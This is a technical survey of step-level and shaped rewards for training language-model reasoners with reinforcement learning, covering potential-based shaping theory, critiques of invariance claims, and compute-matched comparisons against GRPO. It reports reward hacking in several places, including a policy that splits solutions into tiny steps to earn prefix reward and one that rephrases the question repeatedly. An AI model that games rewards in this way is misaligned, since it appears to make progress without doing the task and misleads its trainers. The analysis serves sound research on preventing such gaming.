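| 0 | – | +0.33 | −0.17 |
| 2 | +0.63 | +0.13 | −0.38 |
| 6 | +0.21 | −0.29 | −0.79 |

A group in which every rollout fails now produces an update. On an easy problem, good steps in a failed solution still lose probability, but less than the mistake does. For an instruction-tuned model, Liu and colleagues set negative prefix advantages to zero.

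Failed solutions often contain useful work. Among 3,000 failed rollouts from training, 88% had at least one correct step, and on average 34% of the steps came before the first mistake. Liu and colleagues also tested whether the policy could finish a solution when given the steps before the first mistake. On eight of the 30 problems in AIME 2025, all 32 complete attempts failed, but at least one continuation from such a beginning succeeded.

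That comparison favors the prefixes, because the policy generated 32 continuations from each one. A problem with 32 failed attempts could have up to 1,024 continuations. At a success rate of 0.1%, the chance of at least one success is 3% in 32 attempts and 64% in 1,024, so extra sampling alone could explain some of the eight.

The training experiments are more direct. Liu and colleagues trained three models on problems from MATH, with eight rollouts per problem, and tested them on eight mathematics benchmarks. These are the average accuracies and the pass@128 scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME:

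| Model | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, good prefix | Pass@128, GRPO | Pass@128, good prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7% | 35.4% | 49.9% | 53.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6% | 38.0% | 53.3% | 59.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.9% | 44.8% | 68.1% | 70.6% |

Each training step took about 10% longer than with GRPO. Two other methods that use step judgments but give every token in a rollout the same advantage mostly did worse than GRPO. Liu and colleagues see this as evidence that credit has to go to the right part of the solution.

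One of those comparisons, which involves a method called RTS, is weaker than it looks. RTS gives a wrong solution partial credit for its share of correct steps, but with the constants that Liu and colleagues list, this credit never exceeds 0.00005. RTS is therefore almost identical to GRPO in any group with both right and wrong answers, yet its average for Qwen3-4B-Base was 1.3 points lower. That difference must come from groups in which every rollout failed, or from chance variation between runs. If chance can produce differences of that size, repeated runs are needed to confirm gains of 1.4 to 1.9 points.

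The prefix reward also gave the policy a new way to earn reward without reasoning better. When Liu and colleagues rewarded the entire good prefix, the policy learned to divide its work into many tiny steps, so that more text came before the first mistake. Cutting the end of the prefix by as many tokens as the prompt contains largely stopped this and raised average accuracy from 34.4% to 35.4%. On one problem, the model trained with the full prefix wrote a solution with 26 numbered steps, while the model trained with the shortened prefix solved it in four. Results were stable when the prefix reward was between 0.3 and 0.7, but at 0.9 accuracy fell to 33.0%, below plain GRPO.

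The judge does not have to be very accurate. On 1,700 failed solutions with known mistakes, it correctly identified the first mistake 63% of the time. In 25% of cases it placed the mistake too early, which only withholds reward from some good steps. In another 4.5% it found no mistake, and those solutions earn no prefix reward. The harmful error is placing the mistake too late, which happened in 7.3% of cases and can reward a wrong step.

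The method addresses only the speed of learning. It uses the judge only when the answer is wrong, so a rollout that reaches 8/3 through the claim that $f(f(x))=x$ and $f(x)=x$ have the same solutions still earns the full reward for every step.

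## Reward shaping and when it leaves the best policy unchanged

Long before language models split their work into tiny steps to earn more reward, a simulated cyclist earned rewards for progress without reaching its goal. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained the cyclist to balance and then to ride to a goal. They rewarded it for riding toward the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. It rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 meters, earning reward on the half of each lap that led toward the goal without being penalized on the other half.

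*Reward shaping* means adding a term $F$ to the reward $R$ that defines the task, in order to guide learning:

$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+F(s,a,s')$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $a$ is the action and $s'$ is the next state. The agent trains on $R'$, but the trainer still judges it by $R$. For a reasoning model, $R$ is the correctness reward and $F$ might be a score for each step.

Shaping can bias the result in two ways. It can change the optimum, so that the policy with the highest shaped reward is no longer the best at the task. This happened to the cyclist, and more training would only have made it circle more reliably. Shaping can also leave the optimum unchanged but make a training run of realistic length end further from it. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2023) warns that the choice of network and exploration method can keep a simulated robot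 from reaching the best policy in a reasonable time, even though the shaping it studies does not change that policy in theory. A longer or better-tuned run can fix the second bias but not the first.

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the cyclist's problem to four positions in a line and a goal at the end. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. Suppose the trainer adds 3 for every move toward the goal. A move forward now gives 2 and a move back still gives −1, so going forward and back gives a total of 1, and the agent can always gain more reward by delaying the finish. Subtracting 3 for every move back solves the problem, because going forward and back then gives −2, as it did before shaping.

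### The invariance theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved a general version of this repair. Give every state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its *potential*, and reward each move by the change in potential:

$$F(s,a,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

A reward that arrives $t$ steps later is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, between 0 and 1. Under conditions on how episodes end, $R+F$ and $R$ have the same best policies. This holds even if the potential is a poor guess at how promising a state is.

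The reason is that the shaping rewards cancel when an agent adds them up over an episode of $T$ steps:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The potentials between the first and the last cancel, because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The policy doesn't affect the starting state, so it cannot change $\Phi(s_0)$. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) explains that the term for the last potential vanishes if the episode never ends, $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. Shaping then shifts every policy's expected return by the same amount, so the ranking of policies is unchanged and a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal.

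Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Unless the trainer knows more about the environment, any change to the reward other than potential-based shaping or multiplying all rewards by a positive constant may alter the best policy. Not every later attempt to extend the guarantee succeeded. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), Harutyunyan and colleagues published a way to convert any reward into potential-based form in 2015, but Behboudian and colleagues showed in 2022 that the conversion can change the best policy.

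### The potential at the end

Rollouts end, so the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ matters. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example in which an agent chooses between two final states. The first earns no reward and has a potential of 1,000. The second earns 100 and has a potential of 10. If the agent starts from a potential of zero and there is no discounting, the shaped rewards are 1,000 and 110, so the agent wrongly learns to choose the first state. The same happens for any $\gamma$ above about 0.10.

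The solution is to set the potential to zero in whatever state an episode ends, even if the trainer cuts the episode short, as when a rollout hits the token limit. If the potential rose along the way, the last step then cancels all the shaping reward gained from the rise. Setting the last shaping *reward* to zero, as Grześ had earlier proposed, does not work because the same difference in potential can occur one step earlier, where nothing cancels it.

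A nonzero final potential does no harm in Klassen's example, because every episode ends at the same goal and there is no discounting. This reasoning does not apply to language models, because each complete solution is a different final state.

### What the theorem means for GRPO

For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far. A correct answer is normally worth the same however many tokens come before it, so $\gamma=1$. If the final potential is zero, the shaping rewards in a rollout for problem $x$ add up to

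$$\Phi(\text{end})-\Phi(x)=-\Phi(x)$$

Every rollout in a GRPO group starts from the same prompt, so each one's total falls by the same amount. The group's mean falls by that amount as well, and the standard deviation does not change:

$$\big(r_i-\Phi(x)\big)-\mathrm{mean}_j\big(r_j-\Phi(x)\big)=r_i-\mathrm{mean}_j(r_j)$$

Valid shaping therefore has no effect if the trainer adds up each rollout's rewards and gives every token in that rollout the same advantage. Eight failures still have equal totals and produce no update. Clay and colleagues' milestones and edit-distance scores could help only because they broke the rule for valid shaping and gave different totals to different failures.

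Any step rewards for a language model can be written as differences in potential, because text only grows and each partial solution therefore has exactly one history. A trainer can give the prompt a potential of zero and define the potential of each partial solution as the sum of the rewards leading to it. The only real restriction is the condition at the end, which requires the step rewards to add up to the same total for every complete rollout on a problem. A language model cannot return to an earlier state, but it can keep writing the kind of step that earns a reward. Unless later penalties cancel these rewards, longer solutions may collect more of them.

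Shaping can fail this test and still leave the best policy unchanged. In Clay and colleagues' competition problem, a policy that always answers correctly is best with or without partial credit. But partial credit changes the ranking of the policies below it, which matters if training never gets close to the best one. With partial credit, a policy that always gives the near miss of 118 earns 0.6, more than a policy that answers correctly half the time and earns nothing otherwise.

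### Crediting each step separately

Step rewards have an effect when the trainer gives different tokens different credit. One common rule gives each token the sum of the rewards still to come, because a token cannot influence what came before it. With a final potential of zero, the credit for a token written in state $s_t$ is $r-\Phi(s_t)$. The text before the token determines $\Phi(s_t)$, so the potential contributes nothing to the expected gradient:

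$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s_t)}\big[\Phi(s_t)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s_t)\big]=\Phi(s_t)\,\nabla_\theta\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s_t)=0$$

Shaping therefore works like REINFORCE's baseline, except that it changes from one point in the solution to the next. It can increase or decrease the noise in the updates, but it does not change their average.

The proof assumes that every token has the same weight. The original GRPO formula divides by the rollout's length, so a token's weight depends on what the policy writes after it, and the potential no longer cancels exactly. A positive potential then slightly favors longer rollouts.

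Another rule gives each step only its own reward, which is $\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)$ for every step before the last and $r-\Phi(s_t)$ for the last. If $\Phi$ is the value of the partial solution under the current policy, this reward is exactly the credit defined in the previous section, and the average update is the true policy gradient. With any other potential, the update can be biased, meaning that its average points in a different direction from the true gradient. An error in the potential causes no bias if it is the same for every possible next step, because a constant cancels in the average. If the potential overrates some of those steps more than others, the policy learns to prefer the more overrated steps.

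### Three steps with numbers

Suppose a policy starts a problem with method A half the time and method B half the time. Method A leads to the right answer in 60% of rollouts and method B in 20%, so the overall success rate is 40%. A judge supplies the potentials. It assigns 0.4 to the prompt, which matches the success rate, but after the first step it assigns 0.3 to A and 0.7 to B because B looks neater.

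Here are two rollouts of three steps each. The first uses method A and is correct, and the second uses method B and is wrong:

| Rollout | Quantity | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct | Potential before the step | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| A, correct | Shaping reward | −0.1 | +0.5 | −0.8 |
| A, correct | Reward still to come | +0.6 | +0.7 | +0.2 |
| A, correct | The step's own reward | −0.1 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
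| B, wrong | Potential before the step | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| B, wrong | Shaping reward | +0.3 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| B, wrong | Reward still to come | −0.4 | −0.7 | −0.5 |
| B, wrong | The step's own reward | +0.3 | −0.2 | −0.5 |

The last two rows for each rollout include the correctness reward, which comes at step 3. The shaping rewards add up to −0.4 in both rollouts, so their total rewards are 0.6 and −0.4 instead of 1 and 0. GRPO gives the two rollouts advantages of +1 and −1 with or without shaping.

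The rules disagree about the first step. These are the average credits over many rollouts:

| Credit for the first step | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward alone | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Reward still to come, with the judge's potential | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| Own change in the judge's potential | −0.1 | +0.3 |
| Own change in the true value | +0.2 | −0.2 |

Only the difference between A and B affects the average update. Under three of the rules, A scores 0.4 higher than B. The step's own change in the judge's potential is 0.4 higher for B, so training on it would push the policy toward B, the method that usually fails.

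This is consistent with the theorem. The judge's potentials are valid, and a policy that maximized the total shaped reward would still choose A. But a trainer that credits each step with only its own reward maximizes the judge's score for the next partial solution instead of the total.

This rule can remove much of the noise in the credit. When the trainer credits method A with the reward still to come, the credit is +0.6 in some rollouts and −0.4 in others, depending on what happens later. With true values, it is +0.2 every time. But the trainer rarely knows the true values, which change whenever the policy does, and estimating them by sampling takes extra computation.

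True values would also provide an update when all eight rollouts fail. A step that raises the chance of success from 1% to 3% receives a reward of 0.02, whether or not the rollout later succeeds. But the average update would still be the gradient of the success rate, which Razin and colleagues proved nearly vanishes when success is rare. A trainer who wants a larger average update has to change the objective or accept a biased update, for example by using a stronger policy's values as the potential. A biased update can therefore be reasonable, though the invariance theorem no longer guarantees the result.

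### Testing a published guarantee

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, claim invariance for a bonus they add to GRPO. They trained a reward model on 103,000 pairs of solutions, all with correct answers, to predict which solution in each pair had the better reasoning. Another language model had supplied the comparisons, looking at the structure of each solution and at its individual steps. The combined reward is

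$$r=r_v\,\big(1-\alpha+\alpha\,\sigma(r_t)\big),\qquad \alpha=0.2$$

Here $r_v$ is the correctness reward, $r_t$ is the reward model's score and $\sigma$ maps that score to between 0 and 1. A wrong answer receives 0, and a correct one receives between 0.8 and 1. By the theorem, training on this reward "preserves the set of optimal policies" for the correctness reward.

The guarantee that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged does not hold for this bonus. The proof treats the bonus as a sum of changes in potential, where the potential of a partial solution is its score if the final answer is correct and zero otherwise. At the end of a correct solution, this potential equals the bonus, but Grześ's condition requires it to be zero. If the final potential were zero, the guarantee would hold, but the bonuses would add up to zero in every rollout and have no effect. The potential also depends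 on an answer that the policy has not yet written, so it is not a function of the state. The later steps of the proof omit that dependence.

Two correct solutions with squeezed scores of 0.9 and 0.3 provide a counterexample. Under the correctness reward, a policy can use either one or mix them and still be optimal. The combined reward gives them 0.98 and 0.86, so an optimal policy must always choose the first.

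A weaker guarantee still holds because only correct answers can earn the bonus. If the policy can solve every problem with certainty, then any policy that maximizes the combined reward also does so, since a wrong answer always earns less than a correct one. The bonus only affects which correct solutions score highest, as Zhang and colleagues intended.

Real policies have to trade accuracy against the bonus. A policy that is right 90% of the time with an average squeezed score of 0.2 gets a reward of $0.9\times0.84=0.756$. One that is right 80% of the time with an average score of 0.9 gets $0.8\times0.98=0.784$, so the less accurate policy gets the higher reward. This loss of accuracy is limited because the combined reward is always between 80% and 100% of the correctness reward. The policy that maximizes it must therefore have at least 80% of the highest success rate available. A smaller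 $\alpha$ would tighten this limit.

GRPO can also give the bonus much more weight than $\alpha$ alone would. Suppose all eight rollouts are correct, four earning 0.98 and four earning 0.86. The mean is 0.92 and the standard deviation is 0.06, so the advantages are +1 and −1. The four lower-scoring correct solutions get the same penalty as wrong answers in a group where half the rollouts are correct. The bonus has no effect when all eight rollouts are wrong, so it cannot help with problems the policy never solves.

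None of this stopped the method from working in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. These are average accuracies on five tests of science and general reasoning and five of mathematics:

| Model | Science and general, correctness only | Science and general, with bonus | Mathematics, correctness only | Mathematics, with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.3% | 19.4% | 32.5% | 35.7% |
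| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.9% | 31.1% | 44.0% | 46.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 27.9% | 31.8% | 20.4% | 24.2% |

The bonus increased GPU time by about 11% with the 7-billion-parameter model. Accuracy rose in every case, so the changed optimum did no visible harm at $\alpha=0.2$. One plausible reason for the gain is that groups in which every rollout is correct now produce updates that favor better reasoning.

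*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026) claims more broadly that a language model's progress scores can serve as a potential without changing the best policy, however wrong the scores are. Its proof covers episodes that never end, with $\gamma$ below 1, where the final term vanishes. Its numerical check falls outside those conditions because it uses a three-state task that ends when the agent reaches the third state. With $\gamma=0.9$ and a potential of 1 everywhere, the best policy's value fell from 0.90 to 0.71. If the final term had vanished, the value would have fallen by the full starting potential, to −0.10.

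The best policy stayed the same under all four potentials tested, including one 20 times as large as the reward. But a potential of −3 in the final state and 0 elsewhere would make it better never to finish. The theorem is supposed to cover this case, although it would not arise in the system tested, whose scoring method gives no negative potentials.

A more practical problem is that the scores measure progress toward the current subgoal. When the agent completes a subgoal, it has already earned the high score for it, and the next shaping reward subtracts only the low score for the new one. The agent keeps the difference, so it can gain reward by completing subgoals that do not help with the task.

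### Valid shaping can still slow learning

Even a perfect potential can fail to help. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) trained an agent to cross a 25-by-25 grid from corner to corner, using the value of each square under the best policy as its potential. The best moves then earn exactly 0, and all others earn less. The agent used Q-learning, which estimates how good each action is in each state and usually picks the action with the highest estimate.

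The agent quickly found a good route when the estimates started at 0, but when they started at −1 or 1, it had still not settled on one after 100,000 steps. Starting at 1 makes every untried action look better than the best action the agent has tried, so it has to try them all. Starting at −1 makes the first action it happens to try look better than the untried ones, so it keeps repeating poor moves.

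GRPO keeps no such estimates, so this failure does not carry over directly. The comparison is also between starting values, so it does not show that the agent would have learned faster without shaping. Müller and Kudenko also warn that, with discounting, a small improvement can earn a negative shaping reward. For example, when $\gamma=0.99$ and the potential is 0.5, the shaping reward is negative for any improvement smaller than about 0.005. This problem disappears when $\gamma=1$.

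For a policy gradient, noise is the more serious risk. In the example of methods A and B, if the trainer uses plain REINFORCE and credits each step with the reward still to come, the gradient for the policy's preference between the two methods (the difference between their raw scores) is 0.1 whatever the potential. If the prompt has a potential of 0.4, the estimate from a single rollout has a standard deviation of 0.22, and about 20 rollouts are enough to make the true gradient twice the standard error. If the potential is 20, the optimum is the same, but the standard deviation is 9.8 and it takes about 38,000 rollouts. Subtracting the group mean, as GRPO does, would remove the extra noise at the start of a rollout, but not later, when rollouts have different potentials.

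Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2023), in *A Reminder of its Brittleness*, rewarded agents in the video game Montezuma's Revenge for following written instructions, and described the reward as potential-based. It helped a weak learning method, but agents with it learned more slowly than agents with a strong method that rewards visits to new states. Huang and colleagues blame rewards for partly following an instruction, which narrow the gap between success and near success. Potential-based shaping cannot narrow that gap, because it shifts every total by the same amount. The rewards they tested, such as 0.5 for a partial match, were therefore probably not potential-based in practice, so the result is only weak evidence about potential-based shaping.

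With a suitable potential, shaping can save a lot of training. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Sample Efficiency of Reinforcement Learning with Background Knowledge*, found that potentials from language models sped up learning in two simple game environments, although they note that a bad potential can slow it down. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, took potentials from a small model that compared pairs of images. They set the final potential to zero and capped the others at 0.9, below the reward of 1 for reaching the goal, so that the last step to the goal always had a positive reward. The same precaution makes sense for reasoning, because if the potential just before the answer is above 1, the step that writes the correct answer has a negative reward.

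Müller and Kudenko argue that errors in the potential only slow down learning, so they can use a cheap, inaccurate judge. That holds for an agent that maximizes the total reward, but it would not hold for a language model whose trainer credits each step with only its own change in potential, as the example with methods A and B shows.

Results vary more when shaping comes without a guarantee. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, had a language model write shaping rewards for small grid puzzles without requiring the potential form. On a puzzle with lava to avoid, the model's first reward cut the success rate from 64.4% to 38.2%, averaged over ten runs. On another, where the agent must find a key and open a door, success rose from 2.3% without shaping to 97.6% after the language model revised its reward using results from short training runs.

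## Step rewards computed from final answers and what they cost in compute

Shaping rewards written by a language model rest on a guess about which steps matter, but an answer checker lets a trainer measure each step's contribution. Ideally, the credit for a step is the change it makes to the value of the partial solution, meaning the probability that the policy will reach a correct answer from there. A trainer can estimate that value by having the policy finish the solution several times and counting the right answers. This requires no human labels and no judge of reasoning, but it can multiply the amount of text generated during training by ten or more.

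### Sampling continuations

Suppose a trainer cuts a rollout at three points and has the policy write four continuations from each. One continuation from the first cut reaches the right answer, as do three from the second and two from the third, so the estimated values at the cuts are 0.25, 0.75 and 0.50. The text between the first two cuts gets +0.50 credit, and the text between the last two gets −0.25. The text after the last cut gets the final reward minus 0.50.

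In general, with $K$ continuations $\eta_1,\dots,\eta_K$ from the partial solution $s_t$, the estimated value and the credit for the next step are

$$\hat V(s_t)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}r(\eta_k),\qquad \hat A_t=\hat V(s_{t+1})-\hat V(s_t)$$

This is called a *Monte-Carlo reward* because an average over random samples is a Monte-Carlo estimate. These estimates are correct on average but noisy. With four continuations, each credit in the example has a standard error of about 0.3, so the −0.25 could easily be due to chance.

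*Math-Shepherd* (Wang et al., 2024) uses such estimates to train a separate model, which can then score new solutions without more sampling. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari et al., 2024) instead draws new samples throughout training, so its value estimates always reflect the current policy. It generates nine continuations from every step boundary, counts the successes and discards the text. All tokens in a step receive the same credit.

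One of their examples gives $f(x)=2x-3$ and $g(f(x))=5-4x$ and asks for $g(4)$. The policy should find the $x$ for which $f(x)=4$. Instead, it proposes to calculate $f(4)$, and that step gets a reward of −0.6. The later steps get 0, even though one contains another mistake, because the solution had already failed.

In a second, less reassuring example, the task is to write $\frac{4+3c}{7}+2$ as a single fraction, and two correct, routine steps get credits of −0.3 and +0.4. With nine continuations, a credit can have a standard error of up to 0.24, so noise may account for much of these values.

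### Progress under a second policy

Step rewards based on the policy's own values push the update, on average, in the same direction as the correctness reward, so their only possible benefit is less noise, no matter how many samples are used to estimate them. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) therefore measures progress under a different policy, called the *prover*. A step gets credit if it makes the prover more likely to succeed. The prover must be able to tell the policy's good steps from its bad ones, which rules out very strong provers as well as very weak ones. A prover that can solve the problem from any starting point succeeds equally often after a useful step and a useless one, so both get credit near zero.

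One way to build a prover is to let the policy itself make $K$ attempts and keep the best. With a perfect checker, its chance of success from any point is the policy's pass@$K$ from there. The credits then depend on how hard the problem is:

| Policy's chance of success before and after the step | Policy's own credit | Best of 4 | Best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to 15% | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| 50% to 70% | 0.20 | 0.05 | under 0.001 |

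A best-of-4 prover gives more credit for progress on a hard problem, where the policy's own credits are small, but a best-of-32 prover gives hardly any credit for progress on an easier one. Setlur and colleagues prove that the guaranteed improvement from an update grows with the variance of the prover's credits across the steps the policy might take, and shrinks if the prover and the policy's own values rank those steps in opposite orders.

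The reward has to be the change in the prover's value. Jia and colleagues prove that rewarding the change in any policy's value leaves the best policy unchanged, while rewarding the value itself can lead to a worse one. As with other changes in potential, the intermediate values cancel when the changes are summed over a rollout. If the values themselves are rewarded, they don't cancel, and a policy can collect a high value repeatedly. When Setlur and colleagues rewarded a strong prover's values, the policy learned to rephrase the question over and over without solving it.

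A prover that favors the wrong steps can still bias training, as in the example of methods A and B, because it adds only the progress made in each step to that step's credit.

### Critics and log-probability ratios

A trainer can avoid most of the sampling by using a *critic*, a model that predicts values from the text so far. PPO's second network is a critic, and Kazemnejad and colleagues put the memory for it and its optimizer at 112 GB for a 7-billion-parameter model.

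They also checked the critic's predictions against estimates from 256 continuations. The critic did well on a standard measure, explaining 70% to 90% of the variance in values, but for most of training it was close to chance at picking the best of five possible next steps. Much of the variance probably comes from some problems being easier than others, and a critic can learn that without learning which step to take next. The critic's errors also grew toward the end of a solution, while the sampled estimates became more accurate because the outcome was usually settled by then.

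PRIME, a method from Cui and colleagues' *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (2026), needs neither continuations nor a conventional critic. It trains a second language model, $\pi_\phi$, to predict from answer labels whether a solution is correct. The model's score for a solution is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability it gives the text and the probability a fixed reference model gives it. This logarithm is a sum over tokens, so each token has a score of its own:

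$$r_t=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

If $\pi_\phi$ gives a token a probability of 30% and the reference gives it 20%, the token's reward is about $0.41\beta$. This method requires training and running a second model. The labels apply only to the total reward, so experiments are needed to determine how sensibly it is divided among the tokens.

### The gains reported in 2024

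*VinePPO* and *Rewarding Progress* both appeared in October 2024, before DeepSeek-R1, and their experiments used short solutions from models that are small and old by current standards.

Kazemnejad and colleagues trained two models on GSM8K and MATH, with solutions of up to 1,024 tokens. VinePPO had the highest test accuracy in every case, ahead of PPO and GRPO. It also had higher test accuracy than the other methods at the same training accuracy, which matters if good problems are scarce. On MATH, it reached PPO's best accuracy sooner:

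| Model | Seconds per update, PPO | Seconds per update, VinePPO | Reduction in updates | Reduction in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RhoMath 1.1B | 80 | 380 | 9 times | 3.0 times |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 312 | 583 | 2.8 times | 1.5 times |

The larger model's figures are consistent with each other, but the smaller model's are not, since nine times fewer updates, each taking 4.75 times as long, would cut training time by a factor of only 1.9. Large changes in update time during training could explain the discrepancy.

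These time savings are relative to PPO, not GRPO. All methods trained on 64 rollouts per problem, but VinePPO also generated continuations in addition to those rollouts. For a ten-step solution, generating nine continuations from each of the nine boundaries between steps adds about 40 times as many tokens as the solution contains, assuming continuations average half its length. The accuracy advantage over GRPO is therefore weak evidence of which method uses compute better.

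VinePPO differs from PPO in how it assigns credit as well as in how it estimates value. PPO's best setting credited each token with the final reward minus the predicted value, while VinePPO credits each step with its own change in value. Kazemnejad and colleagues attribute the whole improvement to better value estimates, but some of it may come from the different credit rule.

Setlur and colleagues trained a model to predict a prover's progress and used its predictions as step rewards for Google's Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Final accuracy was more than 7 percentage points higher than with training on outcomes alone, and the 2-billion-parameter model reached the same accuracy about six times faster. The best prover for both models was the 2-billion-parameter model before reinforcement learning, although the policies overtook it within a few updates. The trained policies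 also solved more of the problems that the original model had failed to solve in 256 attempts.

The sixfold saving is in training iterations. That count excludes the sampling needed to train the predictor, which required several continuations from each partial solution.

### Counting every token

Singh and colleagues asked in November 2026 whether step rewards are worth their compute. They ran 1,668 training runs on six Qwen and Llama models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They preregistered each study's hypotheses and main comparisons in internal files, not in a public registry. Many of the runs tested ways of choosing training problems, which gained up to 1.7 points. The dense-reward comparisons at matched compute used only the Qwen models.

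Most of those comparisons trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on the harder MATH problems, with solutions of up to 380 tokens. Each update used eight rollouts for each of eight problems. For the Monte-Carlo reward, the trainer cut every rollout at five fixed positions, drew $k$ continuations from each cut and added the change in estimated value to GRPO's usual advantage. Every run had a budget of 12.25 million generated tokens, including the discarded continuations.

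With evenly spaced cuts, a continuation is half a rollout long on average, so sampling $k$ continuations from each of five cuts adds about $2.5k$ times the rollout's own tokens. For $k=4$, that is ten discarded tokens for every one that the policy trains on. Measured over a run, continuations made up 91% of the generated tokens.

In the initial study, the Monte-Carlo reward with $k=4$ led plain GRPO by 1.5 points after the same number of updates. When both had generated the same number of tokens, it was 14.3 points behind. A repetition with twelve new random seeds compared different numbers of continuations:

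| Continuations per cut | Updates within the budget | Final accuracy | Versus GRPO, equal updates | Versus GRPO, equal tokens | Versus GRPO, equal training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain GRPO) | 599 | 41.2% | – | – | – |
| 1 | 163 | 34.3% | +1.4 | −6.8 | −2.2 |
| 2 | 92 | 29.9% | +1.8 | −11.2 | −5.1 |
| 4 | 50 | 26.3% | +1.0 | −14.9 | −7.8 |

The deficit is smaller when compute is measured in training time, because continuations take less time per token. The trainer only generates and checks them, in large batches, whereas weight updates took 61% of the time in plain GRPO. The same 12.25 million tokens took 0.14 GPU-hours with four continuations per cut and 0.43 with plain GRPO. For the last column, Singh and colleagues stopped GRPO once it had used as much time as the Monte-Carlo run.

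The loss at an equal number of tokens also appeared on three Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters (8 to 10 points) and on GSM8K (9.8 points).

Another of their measurements explains most of this. They estimated an update's efficiency by squaring its average progress along the gradient of accuracy and dividing by its average squared length. A noisy update is long for the progress it makes, so it scores low. With $k=4$, updates were 1.56 times as efficient as GRPO's, roughly the improvement that 56% more rollouts would bring. But they used 11 times the tokens, so their measured efficiency per token was 0.145 times GRPO's.

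### Trying to make it cheaper

Using fewer continuations helped, as the table shows, and barely reduced the quality of each update. With four continuations per cut, random variation among them made up only 4% of the update's average squared length. This is probably because Singh and colleagues added the step credits to GRPO's advantage, which kept all of GRPO's own noise. By contrast, Kazemnejad and colleagues found that nine continuations gave VinePPO better accuracy than one and also saved time. VinePPO uses the step credits alone, so their noise matters more.

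A critic removes the need for continuations. Singh and colleagues used a simple one, a linear regression on the policy's internal activations, and tested two forms of it over 24 seeds. The first credited each segment with the change in predicted value, and its accuracy at equal tokens was 0.4 points below GRPO's, which could be chance. The second used the critic only as a baseline for the final reward, and its accuracy was 0.7 points above GRPO's, but this lead appeared only at the last evaluation. Fitting the critic increased training time by almost a quarter. At equal training time, the first form trailed GRPO by 1.2 points and the second by 0.7.

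This is weak evidence against critics in general, because the regression explained only about 25% of the variance in values at the start of training, far less than PPO's value network did in the *VinePPO* experiments. A more accurate critic would also take more compute.

Because each batch takes so much compute, the trainer can also make several updates from it. In a pilot with three seeds, making four updates per batch raised the accuracy of the $k=4$ reward from 26.0% to 33.7% but lowered that of plain GRPO from 40.8% to 34.9%. Plain GRPO was already making hundreds of updates, while the Monte-Carlo runs were making about 50 at the same small learning rate. Part of the Monte-Carlo runs' deficit at equal tokens may therefore come from too few updates at too low a rate. Training can often use a higher rate when updates are less noisy, but Singh and colleagues did not tune the rate separately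 for each method.

Their fairest test for step rewards allowed solutions of 768 tokens and gave each variant as much training time as GRPO needed to use up its token budget. One variant imitated VinePPO by using value differences alone and making four updates per batch. Another also trained on the continuations instead of throwing them away. These are the differences from GRPO over eight seeds, in percentage points:

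| Variant | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| One continuation per cut | −1.1 | −2.8 to +0.5 |
| VinePPO-style | −1.1 | −1.7 to −0.4 |
| Four continuations per cut | −3.3 | −4.3 to −2.4 |
| Two continuations per cut, also used for training | −5.2 | −6.3 to −4.1 |

None of the variants beat GRPO, but two came close, and the interval for one continuation per cut includes a small gain. Training on the continuations did worst because its updates became so slow that an iteration took 45 seconds, compared with 6 for GRPO.

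The 14-point deficit comes from a compute-heavy version of step rewards, very short solutions, and a token budget that counts discarded tokens the same as those used for training, so it is not a general measure of how badly step rewards perform. When compared by training time, the versions that need less compute were slightly worse than GRPO or about equal to it, which is still a poor result for a method meant to speed up learning.

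### A reward that points the right way can still do harm

In separate stability experiments in the same paper, Singh and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B for 32 updates at ten times the learning rate and varied the weight of the step credits, which they had centered and rescaled within each rollout. They measured accuracy with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. Accuracy was within 3 points of plain GRPO's at weights of 1 or less, but 12.4 points lower than plain GRPO's at a weight of 5.

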